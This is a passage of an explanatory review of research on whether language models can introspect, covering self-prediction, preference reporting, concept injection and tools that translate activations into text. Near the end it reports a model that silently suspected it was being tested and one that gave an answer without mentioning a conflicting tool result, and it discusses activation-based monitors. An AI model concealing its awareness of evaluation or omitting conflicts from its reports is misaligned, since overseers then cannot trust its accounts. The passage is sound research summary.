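An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), reached a more positive conclusion. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. A model predicted its own answers better than a different model that had learned the same facts about it. Song and colleagues reply that this result may have arisen because the two models were too unlike each other. Binder and colleagues also found that the models did badly when the answer would have been long, and that they had no advantage over other models in predicting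 whether a user's hints would sway them.

One suggestion is that a model might correctly report a feature of its answer by working out the answer first, though this would be harder for a long answer. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access but not second-order computation. This method is close to Evans's view that people say what they believe by considering the question itself and reporting their conclusion. By that standard, the model would be introspecting, but only about answers short enough to work out in advance.

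### Reporting preferences learned in training

Researchers can also prevent a model from guessing by giving it a state that nobody could guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025) trained models to make choices on behalf of fictional characters, such as which hotel to stay at. They randomly set how much weight each character gave to each of several attributes, so one might care a great deal about noise and prefer an older building. The models never saw the weights, only the choices that followed from them. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute.

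The models' answers were fairly accurate. They could not have inferred the weights from common sense or from their earlier choices, which were not in the conversation. Further training in reporting weights made the answers more accurate, even about other complex decisions that they had not learned in this way. According to Singh and colleagues, the researchers accept that the models may be drawing on stored knowledge rather than monitoring decisions as they make them. For example, a model might have learned that this character dislikes noise, and use that both to choose for him and to answer questions about the choice. Its report would then depend on the right internal state, but it might be more like Nadia's knowledge of what a friend wants than her knowledge of what she herself wants.

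Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference between models that report their preferences accurately and models that do not. In their version, a character values an option according to the sum

U = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅

Each *x* is one of the option's attributes, such as its price, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and each *p* is the character's hidden weight for that attribute. The researchers used a model's choices to estimate how heavily it weighted each attribute, and compared these estimates with the weights it reported.

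A model learned to make the choices long before it could describe them. Early in training, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Some smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of the truth.

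Atkinson and colleagues found that as the reports improved, the model stored information about preferences several layers earlier in the network. They suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words can use this information only if it is available early enough. Consistent with this, a medium-sized model that normally reported its preferences badly did markedly better when they trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers.

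They then asked whether someone could identify accurate reporters without checking their reports. They trained 32 pairs of models to choose equally well for the same characters, but only one model in each pair reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of what it had newly learned contributed to its choices and to its reports. If the same parts are responsible for both, the report probably has the same cause as the behaviour it describes. On a measure of similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 would mean they were identical, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

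This is the most direct evidence so far that a report can come from the process it describes, at least when researchers created that process. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score does not show that a particular model's reports are inaccurate. Atkinson and colleagues mention that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but do not come from the process they describe. Checking the reports against the model's choices would not reveal this.

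### Asking a model to rate its own state

Researchers often ask models to rate their own states on a scale, such as how happy they are from 0 to 9. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with the models' activations. For each of eight models, they trained probes to recognise the activation patterns that appear when the model writes in a happy or a sad way, and did the same for interest, focus and impulsiveness. These patterns may or may not amount to moods, but they affect how the model writes. When the researchers strengthened one, another model could usually tell from the resulting text.

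The researchers read the probes at every turn of 100 conversations with each model, before and after asking it for a rating. Where a rating was clearly related to the state before the question, that state explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings on average. The state after the question explained about 14%. During a conversation, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus went up while the corresponding probe scores went down.

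Part of the problem seems to be that the question itself changes the state it asks about. A request for a rating typically shifted the probe score by about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message from the user. A question about the length of the model's last answer shifted it just as much, so the effect is not specific to questions about feelings. Describing an emotion can also change it in people, but the effect is milder than in these models, where very little of the earlier state remains after the question.

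The ratings depend partly on internal states. When Martorell and Bianchi directly strengthened or weakened a pattern, the rating usually moved in the expected direction, by one or two points out of nine on average. But the connection is not very specific. In most cases, a rating was more closely related to the probe for one of the other three states than to its own. The ratings also changed little when the researchers asked about the user's apparent feelings instead of the model's, which makes them weak evidence about the model.

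The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones, though more capable models might. Anthropic still uses self-ratings to assess the welfare of its models, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rates its own sentiment much as other recent Claude models do. That agreement could equally come from similar internal states or from similar training in how to answer. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure the state before asking about it, then check whether the rating matches.

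## What AI self-reports can show about content

A language model's report can depend on its internal state and still reveal little about what that state represents. A smoke alarm goes off because there is smoke, but it makes the same noise for burnt toast as for a burning curtain. Similarly, a model that reports detecting an injected thought about bread might be responding to a disturbance in its activations and guessing what the thought is about.

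### Detecting a thought without identifying it

Lindsey's test required Claude both to detect an injected concept and to name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored detection and naming separately. They injected 821 concepts into two large models with publicly available weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In a total of 80 trials without an injection, neither model claimed to detect anything. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama between 4% and 32%. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

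If the models had some access to the injected concepts, many of their mistakes should be near misses, such as "cake" for bread. Instead, 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Even when Lederman and Mahowald left out the "apple" answers, Qwen's wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On their account, a model names the right concept only because the injection makes it more likely to say that word. They told the program that graded the answers to be lenient, though, so it may have counted some near misses as correct, leaving fewer among the wrong answers.

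Lederman and Mahowald also tried to change the model's ability to detect an injection separately from its ability to name the concept. Before asking the question, they replaced the model's "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". This raised the rate at which Qwen named the concept correctly by up to 18 percentage points, but raised its detection rate by at most 11. When they stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer, it detected almost as many injections as before but mentioned the concept much less often, at least for injections in the later layers. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it tended to do so about 12 words into its answer, while correct names came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

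When the injections were in the earlier layers, however, stopping them early made no clear difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Something about the concept must have remained in the network after the injection ended. Lederman and Mahowald point out that effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them.

Even Qwen's claims to have detected something need careful interpretation. At one of the settings where it did well, on 29% of trials it also reported feeling as though it had hands, and on 16% it reported that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say "yes" does not explain all of its success.

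A model's answer can be good evidence of which concept someone injected even if the model does not recognise the concept. "Apple" is almost worthless as evidence, because Qwen says it whatever the researchers inject. But "dog", its second most common wrong answer, came up fewer than 300 times in more than 61,000 trials, and every other wrong answer was rarer. Suppose Qwen says "volcano" on 10% of trials with an injected volcano and on 0.5% of other trials. The answer "volcano" then makes the odds of an injected volcano 20 times higher. A slip of the tongue can be informative in the same way. If Nadia calls a colleague by her own sister's name, she may not have noticed that she was thinking about her sister, but her friends can reasonably suspect that she was.

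### The part of a state that a model can report

Models may name concepts badly in these experiments because much of what researchers inject is hard for a model to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this with the Jacobian lens. For each word, the lens estimates how much a small change in an activation would affect the model's tendency to say that word, immediately or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. Ranking the words shows what the activation generally disposes the model to say. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked high just before the model answered "Soccer". After they swapped the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

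They then took concept vectors like the ones Lindsey had injected and split each into a part made up of lens patterns and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in a typical vector. When they used this part to swap one item for another, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder, scaled to the same size.

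In another experiment, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, which claimed to have detected a thought, and let the model fill in what the thought was about. They injected a lens pattern only while the model was reading the question. The model named the right concept on most trials. When they injected "lightning", it said "lightning" only where the answer called for it, so the injection did not simply make it say the word at every opportunity. This is better identification than Lederman and Mahowald found. But the researchers had supplied the claim of detection, so the experiment does not show that the model detected the thought by recognising its content. They had also chosen each pattern because it disposes the model to say a certain word, so it is not very surprising that the model said that word.

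Models also use information that is not in a reportable form. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict the word, Sonnet chose a suitable adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear when Sonnet was asked which part of speech would come next. A model's failure to mention something is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

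### Why call a pattern "bread"?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the label "bread" for a pattern. Their method of extracting the pattern ensures that it is associated with questions about bread, but it might represent baking or the English word "bread" rather than bread itself.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what a pattern represents. The first is information, or what the pattern correlates with. Researchers look for it with probes, which read a property off the activations. The second is use, or what the pattern leads the system to do. Researchers study it by steering, which means changing the activations and watching what happens. Information and use together are the counterpart of psychological role in people. Tracking theories explain content mainly by information and functional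 role theories mainly by use, but we can treat both as evidence without accepting either theory.

Probing and steering are each weak evidence without the other. Probes can locate injected vectors even in an untrained network, so activations can carry information that the network has never learned to use. As Singh and colleagues point out, a state is not about something just because it varies with it. Steering can show that a pattern affects what a model says, but this doesn't settle what the pattern represents. If injecting a pattern makes a model say "bread", the pattern may represent bread, or it may only help to produce the word.

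Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, choose individual neurons both for what activates them and for what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget dangerous knowledge appear to hide it instead. So a model that fails to answer a question may still have the relevant information.

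### Two labels for the same pattern

Researchers can have both kinds of evidence and still choose the wrong label. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Chalmers describes how a probe could detect from the network's activations whether square e4 held a black disc. When researchers changed the pattern for a black disc there into the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white disc.

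Suppose the researchers had tested the network only on black's turns. They might have labelled the pattern "there is a black disc on e4", but it could equally have meant "the player about to move has a disc on e4".

| Whose turn it is | Disc on e4 | "There is a black disc on e4" | "The player about to move has a disc on e4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | True | True |
| Black | White | False | False |
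| White | Black | True | False |
| White | White | False | True |

On black's turns, both labels are true in the same positions, so a probe would work equally well with either. Steering would not distinguish the labels, because under both, adding the pattern should make the network play as if the disc were black. On white's turns, the predictions differ. If adding the pattern makes the network play as if the disc were white, the pattern represents whose disc it is rather than its colour. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes worked much better when they labelled discs by player instead of by colour.

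No number of tests will rule out every alternative. The network learned the game from lists of moves and never saw a board, so it may represent only which moves can follow which. That hypothesis could fit everything the network does, just as "undetached rabbit parts" fits whatever people do with rabbits.

A more practical question is whether the bread pattern represents the food or only the English word. Chalmers notes that one method of locating facts in a network seems to treat "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Researchers could check whether the bread pattern appears when the model reads a bread recipe written in French, and whether injecting the pattern makes the model suggest butter even when it does not use the word "bread".

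### From concepts to beliefs

If a model represents bread, we also want to know what it represents about bread. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. It also matters whether the system takes something to be true, has it as a goal or is only supposing it. He therefore argues for propositional interpretability, which aims to find the propositions a system represents and its attitude to each. His long-term goal is a "thought log" that would list these propositions and attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record that the program's goal is to win and that it thinks it has an 80% chance of winning if it moves its queen to a certain square.

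Researchers have made some progress in finding simple propositions in a model's activations. Jiahai Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name went with which country. They could then tell, for example, that the model represented Greg, rather than someone else in the text, as living in Italy. But such probes find only the kinds of proposition that researchers trained them to find, and few studies have looked for attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

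It is also unclear when a model's state is enough like a belief to count as one. Researchers can alter a network so that its answers place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The network may then also produce advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, an inference we would expect from someone who believed the tower was there. But it does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The altered network is a little like Mrs T, who could still say that McKinley had been assassinated but could not say whether he was dead.

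Philosophers have proposed standards for such cases. According to Chalmers, Harding requires that a representation carry information about something, that the system use it, and that the representation could be wrong. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should be generally accurate, cohere with the model's other belief-like states, work the same way across different topics, and affect what the model does. The altered network does badly on coherence. Standards like these can help researchers decide whether a state plays the role of a belief, but a philosopher could accept all of them as a description of that role and still think that a belief requires something more.

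### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences, which researchers can compare with what the model says about itself. *LatentQA* presents a model that answers open-ended questions about another model's activations. Researchers train these tools on cases where they already know the answers from the text, and the tools may do worse when nobody knows the answers in advance.

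Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a translator without known answers. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible. They use this test because, as Anthropic explains, nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes, so nobody can check the description directly. They score the result as

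score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the mean scores 0. The translators tested scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score does not guarantee that the description is true. The two copies could have developed a private code in which "rabbit", for example, stood for something else. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of their parts or translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meanings of the words. But the descriptions still contained many false details. When the model was reading about Korean historical records, for instance, the translator produced a false claim that the text mentioned a particular source. Its claims were more often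 true when they concerned general themes or were repeated at several neighbouring words. The researchers could find these errors by reading the text, but they have no similar way to check the translator's claims about the model's thinking.

Researchers can test whether a description of a model's activations helps them predict or change what the model does. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it took the user to be a native Russian speaker, and the researchers later found faulty training examples that could have taught it to assume this. In another case, the model had to give an odd number after reading that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and converted the difference back into a change in the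 activations, and the model then gave odd numbers more often. The edited description did not tell the model to give odd numbers, so this is better evidence that it represented a reward than if the researchers had added a word and the model had repeated it. Such edits don't always work. When researchers tried to make the model plan a rhyme about a mouse instead of a rabbit, they succeeded only about half the time.

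Translations can sometimes reveal what a self-report leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translation suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and registered that something was wrong as it gave that answer. A separate method also showed that the model had relied on its earlier calculation.

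In some transcripts, the translations also indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, though it had not said so. Such translations were more common in tests than in ordinary use, which supports their accuracy. But they also appeared in two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests. A translation that mentions tests might therefore mean that the model thinks it is being tested, or just that tests are the topic. Chalmers wants interpretability to capture this kind of difference.

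The translator is also not fully independent of the model it describes. It starts as a copy of that model, which has learned to write plausible accounts. If the two agree, it may be partly because both tend to produce plausible accounts, so agreement with a steering experiment is better evidence.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that such tools are becoming more urgent because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. The tools are still changing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions in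 the texts had corrupted the Jacobian lens's average. Their improved version mostly discards these positions and also filters out words that seem spurious. The filter may well help, but it relies on a judgement about which words are likely to be genuine.

### What each theory implies about a model

Suppose a pattern in a model's activations appears whenever the model reads about bread, in any language, and leads it to suggest butter. Suppose also that a translation of the activations into words mentions bread, and that the model reports that it is thinking about bread. Even when all this evidence agrees, theories of content differ on whether the pattern represents anything.

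On tracking theories, a pattern inside a model can represent something whether or not the model is conscious, but the theories may differ on what it represents. A model that has learned only from text has had more direct contact with the word "bread" than with any loaf, so a theory based on direct causes might imply that the pattern represents the word. A theorist could reply that people's writing connects the model to bread, much as it connects Nadia to cities she has only read about. If the theory depends on function, training could play the part of evolution, and the pattern would represent whatever it had to correspond to to help the model predict text.

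Functional role theories can also be compatible with the model having content without consciousness. The model connects bread with butter, toast and bakeries, much as Nadia does. If content depends only on these internal connections, the model may represent bread. If it also depends on perception and action, a model that only writes text may lack something that a model controlling a kitchen robot has.

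Chalmers suggests that even a system as simple as a thermostat may have "generalized" attitudes, because it represents the present temperature and has another temperature as its goal. He introduces these attitudes partly so that researchers can study a system's goals and models of the world without first settling whether it has a mind.

A strict phenomenal intentionality theory implies that a model represents nothing unless it is conscious. On Angela Mendelovici's version, an unconscious model's states would only track things or carry information. They would presumably lack even derived content, because Mendelovici thinks that depends on subjects ascribing contents to themselves, and on her view an unconscious model that printed "I mean bread" would not really be ascribing anything. Uriah Kriegel's version appeals to an ideal interpreter instead, so it might allow an unconscious model some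 derived content. If the model is conscious, a strict theory implies that it represents whatever its experience presents, which need not have anything to do with bread.

The experiments do not settle whether models are conscious. According to one theory of the brain, a shared store called a global workspace makes information available for reasoning and speech. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the reportable part of a model's activity resembles such a workspace, but they take no position on whether this involves experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) address the question of consciousness directly in a commentary on that work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

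Accurate self-reports do not help decide between these theories, because both lead us to expect the same reports. A tracking theorist and Mendelovici can both accept that the bread pattern causes the model to write "I am thinking about bread". If the model adds that it really does mean bread, that does not settle the matter either. Those words also come from its activations, and the theorists disagree about whether they express a thought.

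Nadia's reports differ slightly from a model's, because she and the philosophers who study her can all notice in their own thoughts the feature that Mendelovici's definition points to. That gives them a reason to suppose that others who say similar things have it too. A model learned to say such things from people who have the feature, and would probably say much the same whether or not it had the feature itself.
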